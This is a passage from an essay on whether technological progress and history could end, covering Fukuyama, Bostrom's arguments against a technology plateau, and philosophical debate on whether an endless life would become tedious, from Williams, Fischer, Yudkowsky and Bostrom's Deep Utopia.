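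Ten years later, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *History Begins Again*, he still thought that liberal democracy and markets were the only workable options for modern societies, but he no longer believed that history could end while natural science continued. Biotechnology would let people change human nature, he argued, and ideas about just government depend on what humans are like. The biologist E. O. Wilson replied that moral objections would probably stop people from going much beyond gene therapy and minor enhancements.

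If Fukuyama's second view is right, an end to science would remove one obstacle to an end of history but would not bring that end about. People at technological maturity would presumably know how to redesign themselves. They could keep doing so in different ways for as long as they liked, and each kind of person might need a different kind of government.

### Stopping by choice

A ban on invention needs constant enforcement, because a rebel with a secret laboratory may find something that overturns the whole society. If invention ends because people have run out of things to invent, no enforcement is needed, since the rebel would find nothing important.

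Bostrom uses this difficulty to argue that technology is unlikely to level off permanently anywhere near its present state. He considers two versions of the plateau. In one, technology stops roughly where it is now, which would break several long trends. In 2007 he calculated that if the world economy kept growing as it had for the previous half-century, it would be almost 50 times larger by 2100. In the other, technology advances well beyond today's level but stops before it transforms the human condition, for example by letting people live for many centuries.

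He considers three possible causes. He rejects the first, that further progress is impossible, because the laws of physics seem to allow much more advanced technology. The second is that progress is too difficult. If people could manage each step, even a long series of steps would only take time. For difficulty to stop progress, every route, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, would have to require systems too complex to build and test piece by piece, which he finds unlikely.

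The remaining explanation is that humanity decides to stop, and Bostrom sees four problems with it:

- Enough people would have to turn against technology to overcome the present momentum of research.
- The halt would have to be global, with no country or underground movement carrying on.
- It would have to last for tens of thousands of years and beyond.
- Whatever caused the halt must not itself transform the human condition, as worldwide mind control would.

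Lock-in could solve the problems of reach and duration, but it still faces the fourth problem, because an AI that could police every laboratory on Earth for a million years would be a greater change than most of the inventions it suppressed. Technology in such a world might plateau permanently, but not near today's level. A halt on Earth would also eventually be fatal, because the brightening Sun will kill all complex life here within one to two billion years, and escaping requires better spacecraft.

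Bostrom's list leaves out a fourth possible cause, that research is no longer profitable, as in Kortum's model once the population stops growing. Nobody would have to enforce this halt, but it would still have to last, and one country with a growing population or a generous research budget could end it.

### Would an endless life become tedious?

Some of the technologies on Bostrom's list would lengthen lives. Someone who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would live about a thousand years on average. A person could then run out of new experiences even if society had not.

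The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *The Makropulos Case* (1973) that an endless life would become unbearable. His example was Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek and an opera by Leoš Janáček. She drank a life-extending elixir at 42 and is now 342. She has become bored, cold and indifferent, and she refuses to take it again.

Williams thought that "categorical desires", such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up, give us reason to go on living. The desire for food is different, because it matters only if we are going to be alive anyway. He argued that if Elina's character stays the same, everything that could mean something to a person like her will eventually have happened. If her character keeps changing, new things can matter to her, but the person who enjoys them may want nothing that she wants now. In that case, she has little reason today to look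 forward to that person's life.

John Martin Fischer replied in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) that many pleasures are repeatable. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove that they can may never want to climb it again, but people return to good meals, music and friends for decades without tiring of them. The second half of the dilemma is also less troubling if change is gradual. A ten-year-old would find most of a fifty-year-old's interests dull, yet few adults regret having grown up. Bayesian Investor writes in *Book review*, on *Deep Utopia*, that he would expect his feelings about having a purpose to change greatly if he lived for millions of years, and he doesn't treat this as a reason to die sooner.

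In a series of essays on "fun theory" (2008–2009), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky considered whether people could run out of new experiences. In *Complex Novelty*, he argued that learning is enjoyable but leaves less to learn, since nobody can have the same insight twice. Quick learners exhaust a game sooner because they see what its levels have in common, and changing the colours doesn't make it a new game. But a more intelligent mind can also understand more things, such as algebra, which a chimpanzee can neither enjoy nor get bored with. Yudkowsky concluded that people could keep finding real novelty if their intelligence grew along with their experience.

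How long they could do this depends on how fast they have to grow. In *Continuous Improvement*, Yudkowsky warned that if minds need exponentially more resources to stay happy, even a galaxy will satisfy them for only thousands of years. The same reasoning applies to the economy. A mind that started with as many atoms as a human body and grew by 1 per cent a year would need the whole galaxy after about 9,700 years. If its appetite for novelty required only one more body's worth of matter each year, the galaxy's atoms would last 10⁴² years.

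### New to the world or new to you

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, imagines a "solved world" in which machines do everything useful better than people can. He distinguishes being bored from leading a boring life. Technology could remove the feeling of boredom, so that someone might watch paint dry for a century and stay fascinated, but many of us would still think something was wrong with that life. If so, we want our lives to be interesting, and altering our moods can't make them so.

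Life may already become less interesting with age. Bostrom observes that small children make discoveries few adults ever match, such as that they have a body and that other people exist. These discoveries are just as significant for the child even though everyone before them had already made the same ones.

Yudkowsky similarly argued in *Joy in Discovery* (2008) that in a large enough universe, somebody elsewhere has probably found every law of physics already, so a physicist who can enjoy only being first has little to enjoy. People enjoy many things that aren't new to the world. Thousands have climbed Everest since the first ascent in 1953, and chess remains popular although computers have beaten the best players since 1997.

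Some people still care about being first, as the codebreakers and mathematicians who felt useless in 2026 showed. They had wanted to contribute something that others lacked, and rediscovering what was already known would not do that. In a civilisation of 10⁴⁰ people, hardly anyone could be first at anything important, even if invention continued. Bostrom discusses whether long lives and huge populations would exhaust the ways to be interesting. Bayesian Investor reports that this discussion left him confused about which kind of interestingness he valued.

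If something only has to be new to the person experiencing it, an old civilisation has an enormous supply of novelty. Someone who read one novel a week would need 19 million years to read a billion of them. Each child would begin with all of them unread, so a society with births and deaths could go on enjoying discoveries for ever, even if none were new to the world.

A fixed population of immortals with perfect memories would eventually read every existing book and need new ones. They could also choose to forget some of the old books and be surprised by them again. But the more of their past they erased, the closer they would come to the second half of Williams's dilemma, in which the person who enjoys the future is somebody else.
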